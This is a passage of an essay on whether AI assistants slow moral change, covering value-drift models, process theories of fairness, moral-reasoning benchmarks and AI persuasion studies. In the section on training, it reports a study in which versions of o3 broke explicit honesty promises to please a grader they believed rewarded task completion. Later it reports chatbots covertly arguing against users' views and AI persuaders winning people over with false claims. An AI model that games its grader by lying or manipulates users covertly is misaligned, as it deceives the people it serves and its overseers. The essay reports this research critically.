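At each step, the user learns from experience, which moves V towards E by a fraction w of the distance between them. Her assistant's influence then moves V towards M by a fraction α. Finally, the assistant updates, which moves M towards V by a fraction λ. Because M describes her as she used to be, the assistant's influence slows V's movement towards E.

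The full simulations have 1,000 users, 60 dimensions of value, random exploration and the influence of friends, but a single dimension without the last two is enough to show the effect. Let E move by v at every step. Once things settle down, V and M move at that speed too. For M this requires λ(V − M) = v, so the assistant's picture trails the user by v/λ. For V it requires w(E − V) − α(V − M) = v. Putting the first result into the second gives

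E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w,

which agrees with the paper's own derivation. Take v = 0.01 and w = 0.1. A person without an assistant trails the optimum by 0.1. With an assistant for which α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, she trails it by 0.5. The assistant also slows her recovery from a sudden change. After a single jump in E, a person on her own closes nine-tenths of the gap in 22 steps, and a person with this assistant needs 133.

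She may not notice the lag. In the model, people use an assistant more when its picture of them is accurate, whether or not that picture suits the world they live in. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", because user and assistant can fall behind together while the user remains satisfied. The lag grows if the assistant also filters what she learns about the world. When half of her picture of E comes from M, the gap in the example rises from 0.5 to 1.2.

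So far E has moved independently of what people think, but customs and institutions partly follow public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues therefore add a term that draws E towards the population's average values at a rate κ. People whom assistants hold back now hold back their institutions, which in turn give people less to adapt to. This is "double stagnation". If outside forces push E at a speed u, its actual speed is

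u / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)).

With u = 0.01, κ = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, norms move by 0.005 a step without assistants and by about 0.0017 with them, a third of the speed. The gap between people and norms is only about 0.08, much smaller than the earlier 0.5, because the norms have also slowed. A survey of this society would show that people are fairly well suited to their institutions, and it might not detect the stagnation at all.

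"Freeze" is still too strong a word. Tomašev and colleagues prove that in their basic model every disturbance eventually dies away, so if E stopped moving, people would reach it. Fixed values that a company builds into its assistants have a more lasting effect. Suppose the assistant's picture M moves towards the company's values as fast as it moves towards the user's. If E is stationary and α and w are as above, the user settles halfway between E and the company's values. If E keeps moving and the company never revises its values, the gap between the user and E grows without limit.

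E is the set of values that works best for a person in her surroundings, which may be unjust, so E can differ from moral truth. For a white merchant in Charleston in 1850, E probably included accepting slavery. In the model, an abolitionist merchant would count as badly adapted, and an assistant that kept reminding him of his Quaker upbringing would lower his score while doing him moral good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish healthy change from harmful change, and that holding people to their earlier values might protect them when, for example, a society begins to erode human rights. The model supports the claim that assistants could slow changes in values, but whether they would slow moral progress depends on whether the society's values were getting better or worse.

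### How much an assistant would have to add

Tomašev and colleagues recommend that alignment be "reasoning-equipped", among other things, but they give no equation for it. A simple extension that is not in their paper lets the assistant also point out how circumstances have changed, which moves V towards E by a further fraction b. The gap becomes

E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/(w + b).

This gap is smaller than the gap without an assistant only if b > wα/λ. In the example, b has to exceed 0.4, four times the rate at which the user learns on her own.

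| Assistant | Gap between the user's values and E |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Slow to update (λ = 0.05), no pull towards E | 0.50 |
| Slow to update, b = 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Slow to update, b = 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Slow to update, b = 0.6 | 0.07 |
| Quick to update (λ = 0.5), no pull towards E | 0.14 |
| Quick to update, b = 0.1 | 0.07 |

An assistant that keeps up with its user has much less drag to offset, so it helps once b exceeds 0.04. A strong pull is risky because, if the assistant is wrong about E by a fixed amount, the user takes on a share b/(w + b) of the error. At the break-even point, that share is four-fifths for the slow assistant and about two-sevenths for the quick one. Updating an assistant's picture of its user is therefore a safer way to reduce the lag than steering her harder, though Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth.

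The two mathematical models seem to disagree about the effect of learning from users. It drives the feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, but in the DeepMind model faster learning is a remedy. The models differ because the DeepMind model doesn't represent how confident people are. An assistant that mirrored its user perfectly would not hold back changes in her views, but she might still mistake its agreement for evidence that she was right. A better assistant would keep up with her views and tell her that its agreement is no evidence for them.

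Neither model gives much support for a slowdown. A ban on more capable AI would leave today's assistants in use, with the same influence over the same people, and those assistants might have older values if companies also stopped revising them. The models give more support to competing systems, disclosure of what an assistant's advice is based on, and settings where people learn about the world without using an assistant.

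### AI that keeps inquiring

Critics of safeguards can reply that these arguments apply to AI that mirrors people's present values, whereas they want AI that questions those values. In the most extreme version, Bentham's Bulldog would hand decisions to a reflective AI. Some developers already say they want their models to keep an open mind about ethics.

Anthropic sets out the intended character of its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution, and says its more specific guidelines should never conflict with it. *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, by rickmossart, quotes a passage that assumes no particular account of ethics and treats the subject as "an open intellectual domain". Claude should recognise that humanity's moral knowledge is still evolving, and should try to be uncertain to the right degree instead of adopting a fixed framework. In the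 terms of the DeepMind model, a company that succeeded in this would be building in a method of inquiry rather than a fixed set of values, which would be close to process protection.

The constitution also limits how Claude may act on the results of the inquiry. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, quotes a passage that requires Claude's ethics to stay within certain hard constraints and give priority to broad safety, mainly because Anthropic worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail. Claude may therefore reach an unorthodox moral conclusion and argue for it, but may not act on it in ways that breach those limits. This resembles the modest version of the critics' proposal, in which AI offers arguments and leaves the decisions to people.

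In the same passage, Anthropic is more interested in ethical practice than in theory, and hopes that people from many ethical traditions would recognise Claude as sensible and open-minded. This is a reasonable guard against a fanatical machine, but it favours views that are already respectable. Few people in 1700, for example, would have called an abolitionist sensible. The constitution also states only what Anthropic wants. A test of whether Claude raises serious objections to accepted practices unprompted, as in the fish-farming case, would be a better guide to its conduct.

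An earlier project, *ProgressGym*, tried to train models for moral change directly. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train two language models for each of nine centuries. These models stand in for the people of their time. A separate AI learns from the stand-ins' preferences, one century after another, and is tested on whether it can keep up with the values of the day, anticipate later ones, and move the stand-ins towards later values when each side influences the other. To compare value systems, the researchers asked the models about moral dilemmas and worldviews and condensed the answers into a profile with 19 dimensions.

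The researchers compared AIs that only learned each century's preferences with AIs that also projected past trends into the future. Projection brought little benefit. In the test of anticipating later values, an AI that only followed the present scored highest, at 31.7, and the best projecting AI scored 31.3. In the test of mutual influence, the more elaborate form of projection scored highest, by 39.0 to 38.6. The researchers call these results exploratory and admit that their stand-ins reflect historical values only to a limited extent. More than 99 per cent of the documents are in English. The stand-ins were also built from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so a medieval one may contain some information about later centuries.

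The scoring raises a deeper problem, much like the problem with E. *ProgressGym* takes no position on which direction counts as progress, but two of its three tests give more credit for resembling later centuries. An AI placed in the 15th century would earn credit for anticipating whatever attitudes came next, including those that accompanied the growth of the Atlantic slave trade. The researchers also mention having AI assist with moral philosophy, but they did not build this. Without something like that, an AI might learn from history that concern for animals tends to spread, and predict that people will one day condemn fish farming. But it could do so with no idea what is wrong with fish farming, and anyone who gave up farmed fish because of its prediction would be deferring to a forecast.

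## Whether a fair process can be defined without taking moral sides

The defence of safeguards, like *ProgressGym*'s scoring, may rest on an unstated moral position. If nobody can describe a fair process without first settling some moral questions, anyone who protects the process also protects a few moral conclusions. Philosophers and constitutional lawyers have argued over this problem for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

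### Progress as learning

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi defines progress by how a society changes rather than where it ends up. In her book *Progress and Regression*, a society progresses when it learns from its crises and becomes better at solving problems, and it regresses when something blocks that learning. One reason she prefers this definition is that it sets no fixed destination by which to rank societies. Older theories placed every society on a single path with Europe in front, and colonial powers used those theories to justify ruling people they considered backward.

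Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, objects that learning of this kind is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. At the Wannsee Conference in 1942, Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. They applied what they had learned to the problem they had set themselves, so they appear to satisfy the definition. Governments could ban thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, without anyone first becoming better at solving problems. The same is true of gay marriage, where legislators opened an existing institution to people they had kept out for no good reason. Sauer thinks that people call these changes progress because they judge the results good, and that the results would still be good even if imposed by force. He also doubts that Jaeggi's definition avoids ranking societies, because on her account a society that has learned less has progressed less.

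Jaeggi's *Précis* (2025) summarises the book and does not reply to Sauer, but it contains most of what she would need for a reply. She separates first-order problems from second-order ones. A drought that leaves a farming society without food is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no grain stores, it has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs stops it from responding. Jaeggi holds that progress and regression happen only at this second level, and that they depend on whether a society has "learned to learn".

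On this reading, the officials at Wannsee solved a first-order problem for a state that had destroyed its own means of noticing error. The state had no legal opposition or free press, and its victims had no way to make anyone answer their objections. Jaeggi cites Europe's descent into fascism as an example of regression. She also insists that a solution in one area must fit with its effects elsewhere, so a technical advance that leaves people worse off is not progress.

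This answers Sauer's example, but only by making a moral judgement. A regime could gather excellent information about its victims' suffering and use it to kill more efficiently. To call that a failure to learn, Jaeggi has to say that the suffering ought to count as a problem. She could accept this with little difficulty, since she compares progress to concepts such as cruelty, which both describe and evaluate, and she rejects a goal fixed in advance, not moral judgement as such. Her account leaves many moral questions open, but it was not meant to be neutral on all of them.

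Jaeggi has a decent answer about thalidomide too, since the disaster led governments to demand much stricter testing of new drugs, which is learning at the second level. But the ban would have been good for children even if governments had learned nothing else. Jaeggi would probably say that improvement and progress are different things. She writes that if she woke up one morning able to fly, it would be strange to say she had made progress at flying. Much of the disagreement over whether progress requires learning is therefore about the word "progress".

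The choice of word still affects what people want from a safeguard. Suppose an AI persuaded a country overnight to stop farming fish, and nobody could explain why. Jaeggi would have to treat this like suddenly gaining the ability to fly. The fish would be as well off as if everyone had understood the argument. Someone concerned mainly with the fish will side with Sauer, while someone who wonders whether the country would recognise its next mistake has a reason to side with Jaeggi.

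### The judge as referee

John Hart Ely defended a process theory of constitutional law in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), parts of which he had published in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978). American judges have to interpret some very vague phrases in the Constitution. If they interpret these phrases using whatever values they think fundamental, unelected officials end up overruling elected ones. Ely wanted judges to keep the political process open and leave most value choices to it. He compared them to referees, who step in when one team gains an unfair advantage, not because the wrong team has scored.

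He thinks the process malfunctions in two situations. In the first, people in power block the channels through which others could replace them. In the second, a majority keeps favouring itself at the expense of a minority whose support it doesn't need, even though everyone has a vote.

Ely supports this with the Constitution's history. The Constitution deals mostly with procedure, and its attempts to fix particular values in place have often failed. It originally protected slavery by stopping Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and obliging states to return people who had escaped, and removing that protection took a civil war. The ban on alcohol seemed to express a fundamental value in 1919, but Americans repealed it 14 years later. By contrast, five of the eleven amendments adopted between 1913 and the time Ely wrote extended the right to vote.

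Laurence Tribe replied in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980) that deciding who participates, and how, already requires substantive judgements. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Process*, Witt (2024) reports Tribe as arguing that process theories could not get rid of the fights over substance that had produced them. Witt adds that Mark Tushnet attacked these theories from further left at about the same time.

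It is hard to decide which minorities a fair process should protect without making moral judgements. Burglars are an unpopular minority, majorities pass harsh laws against them, and few politicians want their support. A judge who protected every such group would have to strike down much of the criminal law. To protect a racial minority but not burglars, a judge must think that burglary is wrong and that race is no reason to treat anyone worse. Those moral judgements are easy. Judges in 1980 found it much harder to say whether laws against gay sex were more like laws against burglary or laws requiring segregation, and their answers depended largely on what they thought of gay sex.

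Ely anticipated part of the objection. He conceded that fair participation is itself a value, but said courts should promote it because it is the Constitution's main concern, supports representative democracy, and suits judges who never face re-election. These are good reasons for an American judge to prefer his approach, but they don't make it neutral. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) also challenge his belief that courts protect minorities and keep politics open better than legislatures do, and argue that democracy and ideology are inseparable.

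Still, Tribe's objection is weaker against some safeguards than others. Giving both sides in the food assembly equal time requires a judgement about what counts as a side, but fish farmers and their critics could agree on that judgement, though they would find it harder to agree on whether the fish are a party to the dispute.

### Beings that cannot speak for themselves

Ely's theory protects groups that lack political power through what he calls virtual representation, which ties their interests to those of people who have power. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax that fell only on banks Maryland had not chartered, chiefly the Bank of the United States. But the Court said Maryland could tax the bank's land along with other land in the state. Ely explains that Maryland's landowners would not vote to ruin themselves, so taxing everyone equally would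 protect the bank too.

A similar law might protect fish by requiring legislators to apply the same standard of humane killing to fish as to dogs, since dog owners would keep the standard high. But the Court's principle covered property "of the same description", and people who disagree about fish farming disagree about whether a fish and a dog fit the same description. Virtual representation helps only after a society has decided by some other means which beings are alike in the ways that matter.

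The food assembly could appoint trustees to vote on behalf of the fish, but it would have to decide how many. If it allotted seats by population, the trustees would vastly outnumber the human members. If it allotted none, fish would count only as much as the members chose. Choosing any number in between would mean taking a view on how much a fish matters compared with a person, which is the question of depth that Ruiz thinks the expanding circle leaves out.

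An advocate who can speak but not vote avoids that choice. The organisers still have to decide which beings get an advocate, but they can be generous. Hearing the case for oysters, which may feel nothing, takes only an afternoon, while failing to hear the case for fish could do far more harm if fish do suffer. The standard for getting a hearing can therefore be much lower than for getting a vote, and people who disagree about fish might agree to the hearing because it commits them to so little.

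Exclusion can also distort the evidence about who deserves to be included. Buchanan and Powell point out in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that when a society denies a group education and confines it to menial work, its members get few chances to show what they can do. Everyday experience then seems to confirm the false belief used to justify excluding them. Fish farming may have a similar effect, since fish in bare, crowded tanks can't show much of their natural behaviour. The problem would be worse with digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences), because a company could train its system to deny having feelings, or to claim them, and then cite the system's answers as evidence.

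### Whether human control disenfranchises the majority

Bentham's Bulldog uses the argument about participation against keeping people in charge. He expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital. Even if digital minds are unlikely to be possible, he argues, people could create so many if they were possible that they would dominate any estimate of future numbers. They would be morally important, and the liberal tradition gives such beings rights. If they had political rights, their numbers would eventually let them make nearly all decisions. He therefore thinks that in a world full of digital minds, people could prevent a handoff only by disenfranchising those minds.

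He answers the objection that a handoff would disenfranchise humans by arguing that this would affect far fewer beings. He cites an estimate by Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, though he warns against taking the number literally. He also thinks it plausible that democratic participation matters only because it leads to good decisions. Few people object to keeping children from voting, and nobody thinks cancer researchers must consult people who know nothing about cancer before choosing which treatments to develop.

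That last argument weakens his charge against human control. If participation matters only for its results, denying digital minds a vote wrongs them only if they are treated badly as a result. Children have no vote either, but they have guardians, and laws protect them from cruelty. Defenders of human control could offer digital minds the same protections.

Bentham's Bulldog can reply that people would never pass such laws, or would ignore them, as they mostly ignore wild animals. The record on animals gives him some support. But he is predicting how well humans would look after others, and that has to be compared with how well AI systems would do it. Wild animals would elect neither humans nor AIs as their guardians, so the case for a handoff depends on whether AIs would do the job better.

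Defenders can also question how he counts. Using Bostrom's figure, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of such a population would give an expected 1,000 digital minds per human. Allotting votes by that expected number would transfer power on almost no evidence. The calculation is a much stronger argument for researching whether AI systems can suffer, because the research costs little and people can stop if it produces nothing useful.

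Another difficulty is that someone could manufacture voters if digital minds had equal votes. Suppose 10 million people vote on a proposal, with 6 million against and 4 million in favour. A company that wants the proposal to pass would need just over 2 million copies of a system that supports it. Equal votes are fair among people partly because nobody can produce a million adults in time for an election. Digital minds might deserve strong protection and still need a different voting system, perhaps one that gives them a fixed share of seats however many copies exist. Choosing the size of that share would again require a moral judgement.

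People can also delay creating digital minds until they know better how to treat them. The delay disenfranchises no one, because a mind that hasn't been created has no rights to deny, though someone who thinks it good to bring more happy beings into existence will count it as a loss, possibly an enormous one. This gives a slowdown a purpose that the other safeguards lack, since neither a pluralism requirement nor an AI-free zone limits how many digital minds companies create.

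Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs decide what to do with most of the rest of the universe. Many people might accept this, since few have plans for distant galaxies. But it would not help fish, which would stay under human control. He admits that serious moral errors could continue in the solar system, but thinks the compromise is still worth accepting.

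His own plan also requires people to take a side on membership. Humans would choose the tests that AIs must pass before a handoff and judge the results, so the current members of the political community would decide who joins it. That seems unavoidable, because somebody has to decide first and only the existing members can.

### Protecting some conclusions openly

Another response to Tribe is to stop looking for complete neutrality and say openly that some conclusions deserve protection, most obviously the ban on slavery. Sauer's general attitude supports this, since he thinks that anyone who uses a moral standard will find some people falling short of it and should be willing to say so. Ely comes close to agreeing, but only on slavery. He could have treated the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, as a rule about participation, because enslaved people couldn't take part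 in politics, but he thought that explanation was forced. He wrote that the amendment's main point was that slavery was morally intolerable.

A protected conclusion is easier to criticise when it is stated openly. If the organisers of the food assembly write a rule against considering legal rights for animals, someone can object to that rule. If they instead define a fair discussion as one among humans, members may never notice that the organisers have taken a moral position on fish.

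A law can also protect a conclusion without shielding it from argument. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery, but anyone may argue that the amendment was a mistake, and Americans could repeal it by the usual procedure, which they could not have done with the Corwin Amendment. Similarly, a food assembly could hear any argument but lack the power to recommend certain policies.

The harder task is choosing what to protect. Confidence is a poor guide, since both the men who protected slavery in 1787 and the campaigners who banned alcohol in 1919 were confident. Three tests might help.

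One test, which Sauer borrows from Mill, is which arrangement people prefer once they have tried both. Sauer knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back, whereas Americans tried Prohibition and abandoned it.

Another test is whether the people burdened by a rule had a chance to argue against it. Slaveholders had defended slavery for decades before abolition, while enslaved people had no say in the clauses that returned them to their owners.

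Another useful test of a rule is whether people could still correct it if it were mistaken. A ban on slavery leaves former owners free to speak, organise and vote, whereas slavery denies those freedoms to the people with the strongest reason to challenge it. This difference helps explain why a ban on slavery is safer to entrench than slavery was, though Ely may be right that it doesn't explain why slavery is wrong.

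| Rule | Do people keep it after trying both? | Did those it burdens get a hearing? | Can those it burdens still challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of slavery (1787) | No | No | No |
| Ban on slavery (1865) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on alcohol (1919) | No | Yes | Yes |
| A right to farm fish | Unknown | Only if people speak for the fish | Only through people |
| A ban on fish farming | Unknown | Yes, if farmers testify | Yes |

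The tests sort the historical cases correctly, but the people who chose them already knew the answers. The results also depend on who is asked. Many former slaveholders would gladly have brought slavery back, so Sauer's test works only if the people they had enslaved count as part of the society. Sauer makes a related point when he notes that people who say the American South thought slavery was fine forget that the South included the slaves.

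The nearest thing to a neutral rule of membership is probably to hear anyone who objects. Enslaved people could object and did, so a society that followed this rule would have heard the case against slavery without first having to agree that the speakers were its equals. Among humans, the rule would catch many of the wrongs that Williams describes. It fails for beings that can't put an objection into words, and it is unreliable for AI systems that a company can train to object or to stay silent.

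The tests provide little evidence about wrongs that nobody has yet stopped. For example, no country has given up fish farming on moral grounds, so there is no experience of doing so to examine. A cautious society would therefore protect few conclusions, most of them old, and leave recent or untested views open to ordinary politics. This will disappoint reformers, because the conclusion they care about most won't qualify for protection until long after society has accepted it.

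As a more general guard against repeating past mistakes, Buchanan and Powell suggest that people treat even their best account of moral progress as provisional, and trust their judgements more when they formed them in good conditions. Good conditions include accurate information, a hearing for rival views, knowledge of how norms have changed before, and measures against predictable bias. They add that large inequalities make judgement worse, and repeat Tocqueville's example of a letter by a French aristocrat who seems an affectionate grandmother but approves of the authorities breaking the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanging thirteen others.

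But this guard is not neutral either. Buchanan and Powell argue that people can best judge whether human rights are an improvement in a society that already respects them to a fair degree, because everyone can show what they are capable of only in such a society. A defender of aristocracy would call this circular, but it isn't viciously circular, since a society can extend rights a little, see what happens, and use the result to decide whether to go further. But it has to begin by giving some people a chance that, by its current beliefs, they don't deserve.

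### A process that can change its own membership

It makes more sense to judge a process's neutrality on a particular dispute. A process is neutral on a dispute if people on both sides could accept it without giving up their position. The food assembly can be neutral about subsidies, imports and whether to farm trout or carp. It can also be fairly neutral about many moral questions, such as how to weigh rural jobs against lower prices. It can't be fully neutral about whether fish count morally, because its rules of membership and evidence must treat fish in some way before the discussion starts.

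So the process reply still holds, but only in a weaker form. The four questions for safeguards still distinguish a rule that suppresses one side's arguments from one that gives both sides time. But the question of whether those harmed by a rule can challenge it depends on a prior view about who can be harmed. Defenders should state that view along with the rule, so that people can dispute it.

A procedure that sets who may take part can also include a way to change its membership. Existing members sometimes admit new ones through the ordinary procedure, as they did with the amendments that widened the American franchise. A society with such a procedure can treat its own exclusions as what Jaeggi calls second-order problems, which are problems with how it solves problems.

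The same rule may produce different memberships depending on the order in which people consider the candidates. Imagine an assembly of 100 in which 55 members would admit group A and 45 would admit group B. If B applies first, it fails. If A applies first, it joins, and if all 20 of its members support B, then B has 65 votes out of 120 and joins as well. Letting B apply again after each change would remove the effect of order in this example, but it would not help a group that no member ever supports.

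Ely relied on judges because officials who benefit from an exclusion can least be trusted to notice it. But judges also benefit from excluding fish, since all judges are human and most eat fish. An AI system doesn't eat fish, although it has learned from people who do, so it could be useful for nominating groups that an assembly has overlooked. The AI might have a stake in the status of digital minds, however, as would the company that sells it. An assembly could accept nominations from anyone, give each plausible candidate a human advocate for one session, and reconsider the ones it rejected every few years.

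A society that admits an advocate for fish can easily reverse that decision if evidence later shows that fish feel nothing. A decision to give votes to a billion digital minds would be hard to reverse, because they could outvote any attempt to take those votes away. A society can therefore be quick to hear new claims, but it needs much better evidence before it gives the claimants control.

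## Whether AI improves moral reasoning or only changes opinions

Hearing AI's moral claims quickly does a society little good unless some of them are sound and people can tell which. Critics of safeguards usually take it for granted that AI would help, but help could mean any of four things:

- AI gives people good moral arguments.
- People reason better after hearing them.
- People change their moral views.
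- People act differently.

AI can change people's opinions without improving their moral reasoning. A member of the food assembly might reject an excellent argument against fish farming or accept a poor one. She might also come to condemn fish farming but go on buying salmon. Researchers have good evidence that AI changes people's views, and a fair amount of evidence about the quality of its arguments. They know much less about its effect on behaviour, and almost nothing about whether anyone reasons better afterwards.

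### How good the arguments are

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral abilities from 2020 to 2025. All but one scored the models on their judgements about cases, and three-quarters compared those judgements with a reference answer, such as the opinion of crowd-workers or experts. Fewer than half had the models give reasons, and none checked whether the stated reasons had really produced the judgement.

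Agreement with people is an odd test for an AI that is supposed to improve on their moral reasoning, because a model that agreed with the public about everything would score well but have nothing to teach them. Kazeev and Phan similarly complain that benchmarks mostly measure whether models reproduce human values and seldom measure whether they apply moral principles correctly.

Almost every evaluation also used cases in which researchers had already picked out the morally important facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model. They found only one evaluation that required a model to look for the moral issue in a raw stream of information, which makes this the ability researchers have tested least. Critics of safeguards have more to gain from it than from any other, and the food assembly's AI showed it by raising fish farming unasked.

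Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, come a little closer. They generated 1,000 short moral cases and added distractions, which were emotional stories, irrelevant details, or the history of an unrelated chat. Then they asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, with and without the distractions. The distractions changed how many features the models listed, but the content stayed much the same. The models did better than earlier work, including the team's own *Discerning What Matters* (2025), had suggested.

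The method compares a model only with itself, so it doesn't need a human answer key. But a model that overlooked fish in every version of a case would look stable. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models find the right features in the uncluttered cases, so the method can't reveal relevant features that people and models both overlook.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar 2026) also defends the models. It re-examines MoReBench, a set of dilemmas with marking schemes written by professional philosophers. Models that answered the dilemmas freely had earned only about 60 to 75 per cent of the marks. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write marking schemes, as the philosophers had, and the schemes from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers'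 criteria broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. After they had AI models rewrite those criteria, the average score for free answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of these results are less impressive than they look. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either most of the points are common knowledge or the automated grading is lenient. The models also produced more than twice as many considerations of their own as the philosophers did, but about four-fifths of that surplus concerned practical wisdom, framing and humility about what one knows. The two groups produced almost the same number of considerations about consequences, harm and benefit. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results concern structured dilemmas and don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

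Other evidence suggests that models' moral priorities are unstable. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or one of cruelty. Anyone who weighs such wrongs consistently should think A is worse than C if they think A is worse than B and B is worse than C. The researchers ran 12 sets of comparisons on each model. In 36 of the 60 sets, the options the model chose more often in each pair fitted a single ranking, but the model followed that ranking at least 90 per cent of the time in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the two options changed the results in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong with the options in one order and as the second least serious with the order reversed.

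When Wasson and colleagues averaged the answers, four of the five models seemed to share a clear moral hierarchy similar to most people's. But for three of those four, the averaged ranking didn't match any individual set of answers. An evaluation that reports only averages can therefore attribute to a model convictions it doesn't have.

The models in this test had to answer immediately, without the step-by-step reasoning that current systems normally use. People also show order effects. The finding matters more when people let an AI make decisions for them, because they then need its views to be stable. An AI without stable views can still produce a good argument against fish farming, which people can judge on its merits.

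This is roughly the distinction Haas and colleagues drew in *Nature* in 2026 between moral performance and moral competence. A model performs well if it produces acceptable answers, and it is competent if it produces them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the danger that Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

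### Why nobody can check the answer

In mathematics, people would soon detect an argument that only looked like a proof. Someone who doubts an AI's proof can translate it into Lean, a formal language, and have a program check that every step follows from the axioms. They don't need to trust the AI or even understand the proof.

The case against fish farming can take the same form:

1. It is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit.
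2. Fish farming causes great suffering for a small benefit.
3. So fish farming is wrong.

Lean could verify that the conclusion follows from the premises, but a fish farmer could accept the logic and still reject a premise. He may be so sure his work is decent that he treats the conclusion as proof that a premise is false. Biologists can help assess the second premise. People have little besides their moral intuitions with which to judge the first, and moral progress sometimes corrects those intuitions.

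AI tools that can check only part of a moral argument would still be useful. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, expect AI tools to expose invalid steps and words whose meaning changes partway through an argument. For example, an argument might use "pain" for a reflex in one line and for a felt experience in the next. A tool that caught this would improve debate even if people disagreed about the foundations of ethics.

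Snoswell and colleagues would stop looking for moral ground truth, except in extreme cases, and instead assess whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This is a sensible standard for a tool that serves people who disagree, but it is less suited to finding unrecognised wrongs because it favours views that are already respectable, as does Anthropic's hope that people will find Claude sensible.

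The lack of a checker also affects training. Developers can improve a model quickly at tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one, but in ethics they have to reward whatever a human or AI grader approves of. The model might learn to find good arguments, or it might learn what the grader likes.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

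The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, with figures of 87 and 9 per cent.

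A finished commercial model may not behave like this, but the same design could test moral opinions. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders admire concern for animals and another that graders find it tiresome, then ask both about fish farming. If the answers differed, the model's opinion would be evidence about graders' preferences. Its arguments could still be good, and a reader could check them, but she would have no reason to believe the conclusion just because the model had reached it.

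### Talking people round

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI changes views. Across 18,978 text conversations, AI systems and people tried to persuade members of the British public, mostly on policy questions. The human persuaders included laypeople, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for cash prizes. On a 100-point scale, AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

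Speed seems to explain much of the advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it only tied with debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation, about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the slowed one, predicted opinion change very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell which partners had made things up, and they felt they had learned a lot just as often from false claims as from true ones.

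This is about as close as the persuasion experiments come to testing whether people reason better, and the result is discouraging. People might do better when they use AI as a tool than when it is used to persuade them. Clay and Ontiveros compare AI's potential value for philosophy to that of writing, because it could find objections, alternatives and implications that a philosopher would have missed. But they argue for this rather than test it, and they have in mind trained people who look for their own mistakes.

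Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

AI has fewer chances to change opinions in everyday use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to a chatbot they had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the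 single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert campaign was weak partly because people rarely talk about basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation topics to the platform, 40 per cent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned it. On the researchers' broader measure, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations. Even if all of it came from the 60 per cent who did have such a conversation, the effect on them would be about 0.057, less than a sixth of the 0.36 for the open conversation. This comparison overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately and such effects fade.

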